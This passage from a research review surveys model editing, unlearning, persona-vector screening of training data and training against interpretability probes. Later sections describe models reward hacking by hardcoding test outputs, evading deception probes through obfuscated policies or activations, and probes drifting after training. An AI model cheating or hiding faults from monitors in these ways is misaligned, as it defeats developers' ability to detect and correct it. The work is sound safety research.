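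Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, directly tested whether components chosen by looking inside the model are better to edit than others. They started with an existing method for making a model more truthful. It trains a probe on each attention head to tell truthful answers from false ones, then picks the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model writes, the method adds to each of these heads' outputs a vector based on the difference between the head's average activations on truthful and false answers.

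In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, this worked much better at the chosen heads than at random ones. Wang and Veitch tried 16 random sets of 16 heads, and many had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the chosen heads carry truthfulness, because the method uses the same activations to pick the heads and to calculate the vectors. A head with an inaccurate probe may get a poor vector, and could fail for that reason alone.

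They therefore trained the interventions, using pairs of truthful and false answers to the same questions. The score combined truthfulness with informativeness, so a model couldn't do well just by avoiding the question. The trained interventions worked about as well at the chosen heads as an adapter trained across all the attention layers. But they often worked just as well at the random heads, including sets that had seemed useless before.

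Even one head could be enough. Wang and Veitch tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched the adapter, although none had an accurate probe. If five in 24 is typical, a random set of 16 has about a 98% chance of including at least one such head:

1 − (19/24)^16 ≈ 0.98.

That may be why the random sets did so well.

The chosen heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers rather than the text it writes. The experiment covers only one behaviour in one older model. Still, it shows that a successful edit, even a very small one, is weak evidence that the edited location is better than others. Localisation seems to matter more when the intervention is crude. A developer who adds averaged vectors should probably use probes to pick heads, while one who trains the intervention should first check whether random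 heads do just as well.

### When tracing and editing agree

Tracing can match editing results closely when researchers average over many facts. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Such models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, rather than from left to right, using the text on both sides of each blank. Park and Jo also edited facts in each group of four neighbouring layers and measured how often the model gave the new answer.

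In LLaDA, edits worked better in the groups of layers with larger average tracing effects, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. Inaccurate tracing was probably not the reason, because two other localisation methods ranked Dream's layers in almost the same order. Edits to Dream also worked in later layers, where tracing effects were small, so the layers identified by tracing were a good place to edit but not the only one.

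The LLaDA result is compatible with the GPT-J study because Park and Jo compared layer averages, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing adds information about individual facts beyond those averages. Tracing could therefore help developers choose one range of layers for all edits without helping them choose a different layer for each fact.

Even average tracing effects can be a poor guide to where edits work best. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller model, the effects were largest at the first token of the subject, but edits worked 62% of the time there and 91% of the time at the last token. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by testing every group of layers on a sample of 500 facts, which is safer when the developer has the resources to do it.

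A good location was also not enough for longer answers. In LLaDA, edits produced the whole new answer for 59.5% of two-token answers but only 26.5% of four-token ones. Park and Jo traced this drop to having optimised each edit with the whole answer blank, even though the model has to pass through partly filled answers as it writes. When they included partly filled answers in the optimisation, without changing where they edited, success on four-token answers rose to 73%. A control with the same number of optimisation steps, but only blank answers, reached 39%.

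### Removing knowledge so that it stays removed

Where a model is changed may matter more when the change has to withstand attempts to undo it. In unlearning, a developer trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as information that could help someone build a weapon. The model may stop stating the knowledge but still contain it, and a little further training can then bring it back.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that causal tracing tends to pick the wrong parts of the model for this purpose. In their account, some feed-forward blocks retrieve stored information about a subject, and later parts extract the answer and format it. Tracing measures effects on the output, so it tends to pick the parts that extract the answer. Training those parts may block only one way of extracting the fact.

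To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, using a dataset of 1,567 baseball, basketball and football players. They picked the layers where accuracy rose rapidly, then trained only the feed-forward blocks in those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes. The training also included other facts and general text, to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They did this with three models of seven to nine billion weights.

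Guo and colleagues tested whether the change lasted by retraining the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes, then asking about the other half. Models edited at the locations causal tracing identified recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup layers. Edits at the lookup layers also carried over much better from the original prompt to multiple-choice questions. After the edits guided by tracing, probes could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

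The controls are strong evidence that location mattered. Guo and colleagues also trained random parts of the model, random feed-forward blocks, all the feed-forward blocks, and the whole model. Most of the restricted versions trained the same number of weights. The random feed-forward blocks are an especially useful control because they help rule out the possibility that the lookup layers did better only because feed-forward blocks are easier to edit. In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues removed the same number of weights in each case instead of retraining them, and the lookup layers still gave the most robust results.

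But the advantage depended on the task. When the goal was to change the sport of all basketball, all baseball or all football players to golf, most edit locations did about equally well. The relearning test could separate the methods on only one task. Wherever the edits were, the knowledge came back too easily when a whole sport had been changed, and hardly at all on a broader set of facts. The researchers also chose the lookup layers by hand, so another team might choose differently.

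The results may differ from those of the GPT-J study partly because the tests were different. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit worked on the original prompt and its paraphrases, and edits at many locations can pass that test. They did not try to make the model relearn the old fact.

Other research on unlearning is less favourable to localisation. *LACUNA* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which success did not depend on training the weights that localisation methods had selected. Such methods are hard to check because nobody knows which weights of an ordinary model hold a fact, and comparing two methods only shows whether they agree. *LACUNA* avoids this problem by choosing which weights will store new information before the model learns it, so the correct weights are known in advance.

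Overlap between a model's internal representations matters as well as the location of the weights being trained. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares different models using the same data and the same three unlearning algorithms. Unlearning did less damage to other knowledge in models whose representations overlapped less. If the knowledge to be removed shares most of its structure with knowledge the developer wants to keep, training exactly the right weights may still damage both.

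### Screening training data with persona vectors

Internal measurements can also help a developer choose training examples, and would be most useful when the data's harm is hard to see by reading it. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that even training on maths problems with wrong solutions made a model more "evil". That data contains no malicious text, so a search for such text would not flag it.

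The same Anthropic research introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To compute one, a developer describes the trait in words. A language model turns the description into questions and two opposing sets of instructions, one to show the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers the questions under both, and

persona vector = average activation when showing the trait − average activation when suppressing it.

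To screen a training example, the developer compares the activations for its answer with those for the answer the model would have given anyway:

projection difference = v · (a_training − a_own)

Here v is the persona vector, a_training is the activation for the training answer, and a_own is the activation for the model's own answer. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), a_training = (3, 4) and a_own = (2, 1). The difference between the activations is (1, 3), so the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. A positive score suggests that training on the example will push the model towards the trait. If the two activations were the same, the score would be zero, because the model would have little to learn from the example. A developer can average the scores over a dataset to decide whether to inspect it. The vector is not used in the training calculation, unlike a probe used as a reward.

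The Anthropic researchers found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. A developer can measure that movement only after training, so the correlation doesn't by itself validate screening. Screening also requires that the data's projection onto the vector predict what training will do.

### How well the screening works

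In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or wrong maths solutions. They scored every example, removed either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones, and retrained the model. A language-model judge then rated the retrained model for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

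They compared the projection difference with a score that needs less compute, v · a_training, which leaves out the model's own answer. They also tested two slower methods that use gradients. Influence functions estimate how training on an example affects the model's output on a particular test question. Concept Influence, their own method, estimates how that training affects the activation along the persona vector.

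Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, the model's evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset, and about ten times higher after training on the selected examples. The examples' scores therefore ranked them by their effect on training, not just by whether the text sounded evil.

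But the two projection scores did much worse on the maths mistakes. The one that needs less compute sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. This is a serious weakness, because a human reader would also miss this sort of data. On medical advice and opinions, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour the judge looks for, the projection scores were competitive with the gradient methods. For sycophancy, the projection difference was the best method on both datasets.

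The mathematics may explain why. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is roughly a simplified form of Concept Influence. It ignores the curvature of the loss and assumes that a change to the activations on one text carries over unchanged to other texts. That assumption is reasonable when the training examples resemble the test questions, but much less so when the model is trained on arithmetic and tested with questions about revenge.

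The projection scores are much faster, however. On 1,000 examples, the faster one took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. As tested, the gradient methods also used answers from the already fine-tuned model, so they are better suited to cleaning a dataset after a bad run than to screening it beforehand.

Training Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the safest 5% of conversations, as ranked by the projection score that takes less compute, gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data, since the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. Training on a random 5% would show how much the ranking contributed.

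This is the closest thing to an independent replication of the screening method. A different team did the work, but their tests on deliberately bad data used the same two models and judging procedure as the Anthropic research. Other studies have replicated different parts of that research. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors computed early in a model's training could still steer the finished model. This shows that the directions are stable, but not that they can identify harmful training data.

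### When a direction controls behaviour but misjudges data

The distinction between involvement, sufficiency and superiority applies to directions as well as layers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that fine-tuning on harmful data had strengthened. Steering a single feature made normal models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time, so the feature was sufficient to cause the behaviour. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found stories about villains and domination.

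Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on the same content did once Vetter and colleagues turned it into questions and answers. A document can therefore match a harmful direction closely and still do little harm in training, perhaps because it doesn't teach the model how to respond to a user. Discarding every matching document would remove a lot of harmless fiction.

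The training method can also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers steered a model away from a harmful persona while fine-tuning all its weights on bad medical advice. This raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while steering by the same amount in a random direction lowered it. Training may have compensated by pushing the weights further towards the persona, which showed once the steering stopped. With the same data and training method, removing the persona direction from the activations altogether reduced misalignment. The increase comes from a single training run per condition on a seven-billion-weight model, so it may not generalise. But it is a good reason to test a planned intervention on a small training run first, even when the direction is known to control the behaviour.

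## What happens when the signal becomes the training target

A developer who screens data with a persona vector could also reward the model for a low reading on that vector, or on any other probe. The risk is that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Training can lower a probe's reading by removing the fault, or by changing the model so that the probe no longer detects the fault.

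The reading itself doesn't show which of these happened. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions dishonestly. A probe flags 90% of the dishonest answers and, by mistake, 10% of the honest ones, so the share of all answers that it flags is

0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 42%.

After training, the probe flags 14%. The model may now be dishonest only 5% of the time, with the probe working as well as before:

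0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%.

Or the model may be as dishonest as ever, with the probe catching only 20% of its dishonest answers:

0.40 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 14%.

Fresh data doesn't help here, although it would expose weights that fit their calibration set too closely or a low score that was due to bad luck. The probe misclassifies fresh answers in the same way, so the developer needs another way to find dishonest answers, such as checking a sample by hand.

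### How a probe score enters the reward

In reinforcement learning, the developer usually subtracts the probe's score from the reward for the task:

reward = task reward − λ × probe score

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The standard training methods are called policy gradients, after the term "policy" for the model in training. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training changes the weights in the direction

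average over attempts of (reward − average reward) × gradient of ln(probability of the attempt).

The reward enters this formula as a plain number. The method differentiates only the probability of the attempt, so no gradient passes through the probe, and the calculation does not show how changing the activations would lower the probe's score. If the probe reads the model being trained, the full derivative of the expected reward has a second term, the average of −λ × the gradient of the probe score, which policy gradients leave out. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026), a study from FAR.AI, proves this for the methods now in common use.

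If a developer adds a probe's score to the supervised fine-tuning loss, every training step moves the activations in whatever direction lowers the score, whether or not the answers improve.

Policy gradients still optimize against the probe, because the reward determines which attempts become more likely. In this invented example, λ is 1 and the model makes four attempts at one exercise.

| Attempt | Task reward | Probe score | Reward | Reward minus average |
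|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| Cheats, probe flags it | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| Cheats, probe misses it | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.55 |

Training reinforces honest solutions and undetected cheats equally, but only when the model produces them. If the model often solves the exercise honestly and almost never cheats undetected, honest solutions will probably take over. If it can't solve the exercise at all, only undetected cheats get a high reward.

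In a small experiment, whether a model learned to cheat depended heavily on what it already did. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, using a faulty answer checker that also accepted one particular wrong number. The fault made no difference until the problems were harder and the prompt included the wrong number and an example of copying it. The model then stopped doing the arithmetic within about five training steps. When the checker also required written working, cheating stayed close to zero and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The model already wrote honest working and never wrote fake working that ended in the wrong number, so training could reinforce only honest working. The experiment had no probe penalty and only one run per condition, and a larger model might produce kinds of answers that this one didn't.

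### Using probes to reward factual accuracy

In February 2026, Goodfire, a company that builds tools for interpreting models, used probes as a reward to try to reduce hallucinations (false statements that models make up) in Gemma-3-12B-IT (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, *Features as Rewards*). Checking claims with web searches throughout training is too slow and expensive, so the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a sample of claims on the web once. They then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations.

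The system uses four probes. One finds the factual claims in a text, and another estimates whether each claim is false. When it flags a claim, Gemma has to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it. The other two probes score the retractions and the corrections. The reward is

reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

where the original Gemma rates the last two. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. By Prasad and colleagues' estimate, paying Gemini to check everything would have cost about $344,000.

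During training, the model wrote a correction, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processed that text, and the two reward probes read the copy's activations. Changes to the trained model's activations could therefore affect the reward only by changing its text, so the second term in the formula above is zero, not just left out.

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks, also uses a frozen copy for this reason. It adds that an accurate probe can still be useless as a reward if it gives almost the same score to every task the model currently writes. The differences from the average score then vanish, leaving nothing to reinforce.

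Hallucinations fell by 58% on held-out prompts. This was with the full system running, in which Gemma drafted 32 responses to each flagged claim and the probes picked the best. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model, which made fewer false claims even without help
- 35 points came from placing the corrections in the text as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the text more accurate
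- 13 points came from corrections and retractions that resolved the errors themselves.

Only the first part is a change in how the model writes unaided. Much of the second part does not depend on the training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a post that accompanied the paper, reports that placing corrections in the untrained model's text gave a 24.9% reduction through the same effect. In total, the untrained model with the monitoring probes achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so the reward training explains at most about half of the 58%.

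The reward probes still seem to work after training. When Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, the responses selected were just as successful, although this test used a single training run. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not lower its error count by saying less. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the original model's, while MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

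The weakest part of the evidence is the final check, because the Gemini set-up that labelled the probes' training data also judged the results. If Gemini tends to mark some kind of false claim as true, the probes will learn to do the same, training will reinforce such claims, and the evaluation will count them as an improvement. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, which makes a large error of this kind less likely. A fact-checker that had no part in building the probes would provide a better test.

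The frozen copy also can't prevent training from favouring text that misleads the probes, since a false correction still earns a high reward if the probes score it highly. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in this case, the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probes, but they accept that more training could change that.

### Two ways of training against toxicity

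Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma both with and without a gradient through the probe. To train without the gradient, they had the model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then marked the reply with the lowest probe score as preferred and the reply with the highest as rejected. They then used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones. They computed the scores on the original model before training began, so the probe was in effect applied to a frozen copy. As a control, they chose the pairs with an ordinary toxicity classifier whose only input is the text.

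The tests after training used two kinds of probe: held-out probes, which came from the original model but were not used in training, and retrained probes, which were fitted to the trained model's activations.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

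All three methods reduced toxicity from the 23% measured before training, but the probes worked worst on the model that Wehner and Fritz trained without any probe. They suggest that choosing pairs by probe score creates a training incentive to keep the features that the probes use. Alternatively, because the classifier also labeled the test replies as toxic or not, training on its labels may have removed the plainly toxic replies and left borderline ones, which are harder for any probe to detect.

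The result may not be repeatable. Wehner and Fritz trained each model once and call their results noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% is four replies.

In the version that backpropagates through the probe, the model was fine-tuned on toxic comments with the probe's reading added to the loss as a penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning on these comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. With the penalty, the probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, and a retrained probe reached 0.973. Without the penalty, the AUC was 0.974.

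The penalty did little damage to the probe, but this is less reassuring because it also did little to change the behaviour. Wehner and Fritz also tried penalties 10, 100 and 1,000 times stronger, and none of them reliably made the replies less toxic. Toxicity is also easy to see in a model's text, so a probe isn't needed to find it. Probes would be much more useful against deception, but the results there are mixed. Wehner and Fritz cite a 2025 study by Cundy and Gleave in which training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up. Other researchers have found that models trained against monitors of their written reasoning can also learn to evade those monitors.

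### When a penalty produces honest models

*The Obfuscation Atlas* looks at the conditions that lead to each result. Taufeeque and colleagues gave models programming exercises in which the model could see the test that its program had to pass. They also penalised long answers, so the highest reward went to short programs that "hardcoded" the expected result and solved nothing. They then subtracted a deception probe's score from the reward. They distinguish three outcomes:

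- an honest policy, in which the model solves the exercise properly
- an obfuscated policy, in which the model cheats and its text gets a low probe score, even when the original model processes that text
- obfuscated activations, in which the model cheats and its own activations have changed so that the probe misreads them.

If the penalty is too weak, a model may also cheat openly despite losing reward. Goodfire's frozen copy prevents obfuscated activations from earning a reward, but not obfuscated policies.

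Developers often add a second penalty, on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original:

reward = task reward − λ × probe score − β × distance from the original model

Taufeeque and colleagues found that raising the penalties λ and β made honest policies substantially more likely. Setting both high enough removed the cheating without making the models worse at programming. In all four models they studied, the honest versions passed as many tests as versions trained with no incentive to cheat.

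An invented example shows why the two penalties work better together. Suppose an honest solution earns a task reward of 0.7, with a probe score of 0.1 and a distance of 0.1 from the original model. An obvious cheat earns 1.0, with a probe score of 0.9 and a distance of 0.3. A cheat that the probe misses also earns 1.0, with a probe score of 0.1, but its distance is 0.8 because it is very unlike the original model's usual output.

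| λ | β | Honest solution | Obvious cheat | Undetected cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The honest solution has the highest reward only when the probe penalty and the distance penalty both apply. With just the probe penalty, the undetected cheat has the highest reward, and with just the distance penalty, the obvious one does. This result also depends on the original model being mostly honest. If undetected cheating were already common in its output, the distance penalty would do little to discourage it.

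### Probes that fail without any pressure

A probe can stop working even if nobody trains against it. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on the exercises with no probe penalty, the AUC of deception probes built from examples in other settings fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. An AUC of 0.38 is worse than chance, meaning the probe tended to rank honest programs as more deceptive than hardcoded ones. A new probe built from labelled examples of the exercises reached 1.00, so the models still represented the difference between hardcoding and solving, but in a form that the general deception probes could not detect.

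This is representation drift, a change in how a model encodes a concept that makes an existing probe inaccurate. Adding the probe penalty did not increase the drift, so a probe can fail even when the model was not trained against it. A developer who never puts a probe in the reward therefore still has to test it again after training. Autoencoders also had to be tested again after pruning.

One possible cause is that the models came to treat hardcoding as legitimate. The share of responses that endorsed it as acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards. If a model sees hardcoding as legitimate, its activations may no longer resemble those of a model that is deceiving someone. The general probe might then be detecting deception correctly but missing the cheating that the developer wanted it to find.

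Taufeeque and colleagues also retrained the general probes on the trained model, but the drop affected those probes too. The researchers needed labelled examples of hardcoding. Developers can easily label these in a programming exercise with a known shortcut, but labelling is much harder when they don't know what kind of cheating to look for.

Training can shift a probe's readings so that the original cutoff fails, even though the probe still ranks examples well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies models trained by reinforcement learning on problems that sometimes can't be solved from the information given. A probe fitted to the original model separated solvable from unsolvable problems with 99% accuracy, giving positive readings to the solvable ones. The researchers applied the same probe to ten training runs in which the model's honest behaviour collapsed. Average readings were now between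 +2 and +13 for unsolvable problems and between +22 and +27 for solvable ones. Solvable problems still tended to rank higher, so the AUC was 0.92–0.99, but with the original cutoff of zero, the probe would label a typical unsolvable problem as solvable.

A high AUC after training therefore doesn't show that an existing alarm still works. Wehner and Fritz suspect a similar shift in their fine-tuned models and think that resetting the cutoff would restore much of the accuracy. A developer needs some labelled examples from the trained model to reset it.

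Drift isn't inevitable. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text on models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The probes transferred with almost no loss when they read activations at the words of the text, but only partly at the last position, where the model forms its answer. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful prompts transferred from four original models to chat and reasoning models trained from them. Both studies concern properties of the text given to a model. The programming exercises concern the model's own conduct, which the training had changed, so it isn't surprising that the probes did worse there.

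### The dispute over training on interpretability tools

In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". His rule is to train only on a model's final output, never on the process that produced it or the tools used to examine that process. Developers need those tools to detect when a model is misbehaving. If they also train on the tools, he argues, the model will learn to hide its thinking, and developers will be unable to see it when they most need to.

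The case for this rule is strongest for faults that can't be detected any other way. Suppose the developer in the example at the start of this section could check answers only with the probe. The drop from 42% to 14% would then look like a success in both cases, and the developer might release a model that was as dishonest as before. If the developer didn't train on the probe, the fault would remain, but the developer would at least know about it.

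Steven Byrnes accepts the rule for language models trained in the straightforward way. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he defends research on a different design, based on his account of the human brain. A person can feel distress from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs. Byrnes argues that this reward changes a person's desires but not their beliefs, so learning doesn't directly corrupt the beliefs that the reward system responds to, whereas language models don't separate beliefs from desires in this way.

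Byrnes later conceded in an addition to his post that if a deceptive plan that avoids the alarm occurs by chance, the reward will still make it more common. The reward reinforces the undetected cheat in the table of four attempts in the same way. A frozen copy offers the same partial protection as his design, because the reward never changes the model that the probe reads.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on a model's behaviour but not on its internals. Some aims may be easier to specify using internals, such as training a model not to behave well only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda argues that researchers should find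 out how easily these methods break interpretability tools, since nobody yet knows. He doesn't claim that companies should use the methods in their leading models.

Nanda also doubts that there is much to lose at present, since he does not trust any existing lie detector. One commenter on his post argued that AI companies will adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Another disagreed, pointing out that the reward models companies have used for years to score answers amount to a probe on a model's last layer, and that this doesn't seem to have done interpretability much harm. This is only partly reassuring, because reward models score the quality of answers and few people rely on them to detect deception.

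Goodfire makes its case in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, which concedes that simple ways of training against a probe teach a model to fool it. It proposes arranging training so that the easiest way to a higher reward is the behaviour the developer wants, rather than trying to "fight backprop", the process that calculates a model's gradients. The hallucination work is its main example. It also proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Tools that need little compute would suit training, which uses them constantly. Slower, more powerful ones, such as models that answer questions about another model's activations, would suit a single thorough test before release. Goodfire sells a platform for this kind of work, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but it does state the plan's main weakness: many interpretability tools share assumptions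 about how models represent things, which limits how different the two sets can be.

An intermediate view is that developers may train on any measure, provided they keep some uncorrelated measures out of training. Much the same view appears in the reply to MacDermott's post on misalignment detectors. Mowshowitz's stricter rule keeps every internal measure out of training, while Goodfire and Nanda would hold out fewer. The number of measures a developer can safely train on depends on how independent the remaining ones are.

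### How independent the reserved measures are

If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, only 4% of faults will get past both. If they share a blind spot, as many as 20% may get past both, in which case the second check adds nothing. Training can also create a shared blind spot.

Comparing the probes' weights gives some indication of how independent the probes are. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different samples and measured how closely their directions agreed, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.25. At that level of agreement, if training moves a model's activations directly against one probe, the reading of another probe of equal overall weight will fall only a quarter as much, so the second probe keeps a fair amount of independent information.

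But measures can fail together without sharing a direction. The drift in the programming exercises affected general deception probes that were not used in training, including ones built afterwards. Ten such probes could have all given the same wrong result. A developer would do better to test for this by training a small model against one measure and checking whether the others still detect known faults.

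Nanda worries that repeatedly updating a probe during training to keep up with the model will eventually make the model hard to probe at all, whereas after training against a frozen probe, a developer can probably fit a new one. He also suspects that updating the probe would make the training work better, so developers will be tempted to do it. A commenter replied that if developers could fit a new probe after every earlier shift in the model's representations, there is no clear reason to expect the next shift to be worse.

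The evidence so far doesn't settle whether updating probes during training helps. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodically retraining the probe made little difference to how often models ended up honest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen and continuously updated probes when training models to be safer and more honest, and tests whether the target property remains detectable afterwards. As its title indicates, the paper presents the approach as able to preserve monitoring.

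### Whether honest solutions are easy to find

Studies that report honest models differ from those that report evasion in what the models could do to earn the reward. In Goodfire's experiment, a model that doesn't know a fact can always retract the claim, which takes no special skill. In the programming exercises, the models could solve many of the problems properly. In both cases, the models could earn good rewards with honest answers.

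Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner (2025) tested the opposite case by rewarding models for producing the outputs that the probe was meant to detect, as long as the probe's score stayed low, so no honest answer could earn a high reward. The models learned to evade standard linear probes. About 30% of the effect remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so some of it came from changed activations, even though training passed no gradient through the probe. Probes that combined information across the text in other ways resisted the evasion.

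Their deliberately adversarial set-up rewarded the fault itself, which developers would not normally do. But developers might do so by accident when a task is too hard for the model to complete honestly and the model can satisfy the checker some other way. Taufeeque and colleagues' result doesn't cover that case, because their models could pass the tests honestly.

Nanda expects training to favour whatever is easiest to learn, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than the honest behaviour is to learn. This is a much lower standard than being impossible to evade, and it explains why the same probe could be safe to train on for one task and unsafe for another. A developer can estimate how hard the honest behaviour is to learn by sampling the model many times before this training and counting how often it earns the task reward honestly. If it does so in 300 of 1,000 attempts, training has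 plenty of honest behaviour to reinforce. If it never does, a falling probe score is much more likely to mean that the model has learned to evade the probe.
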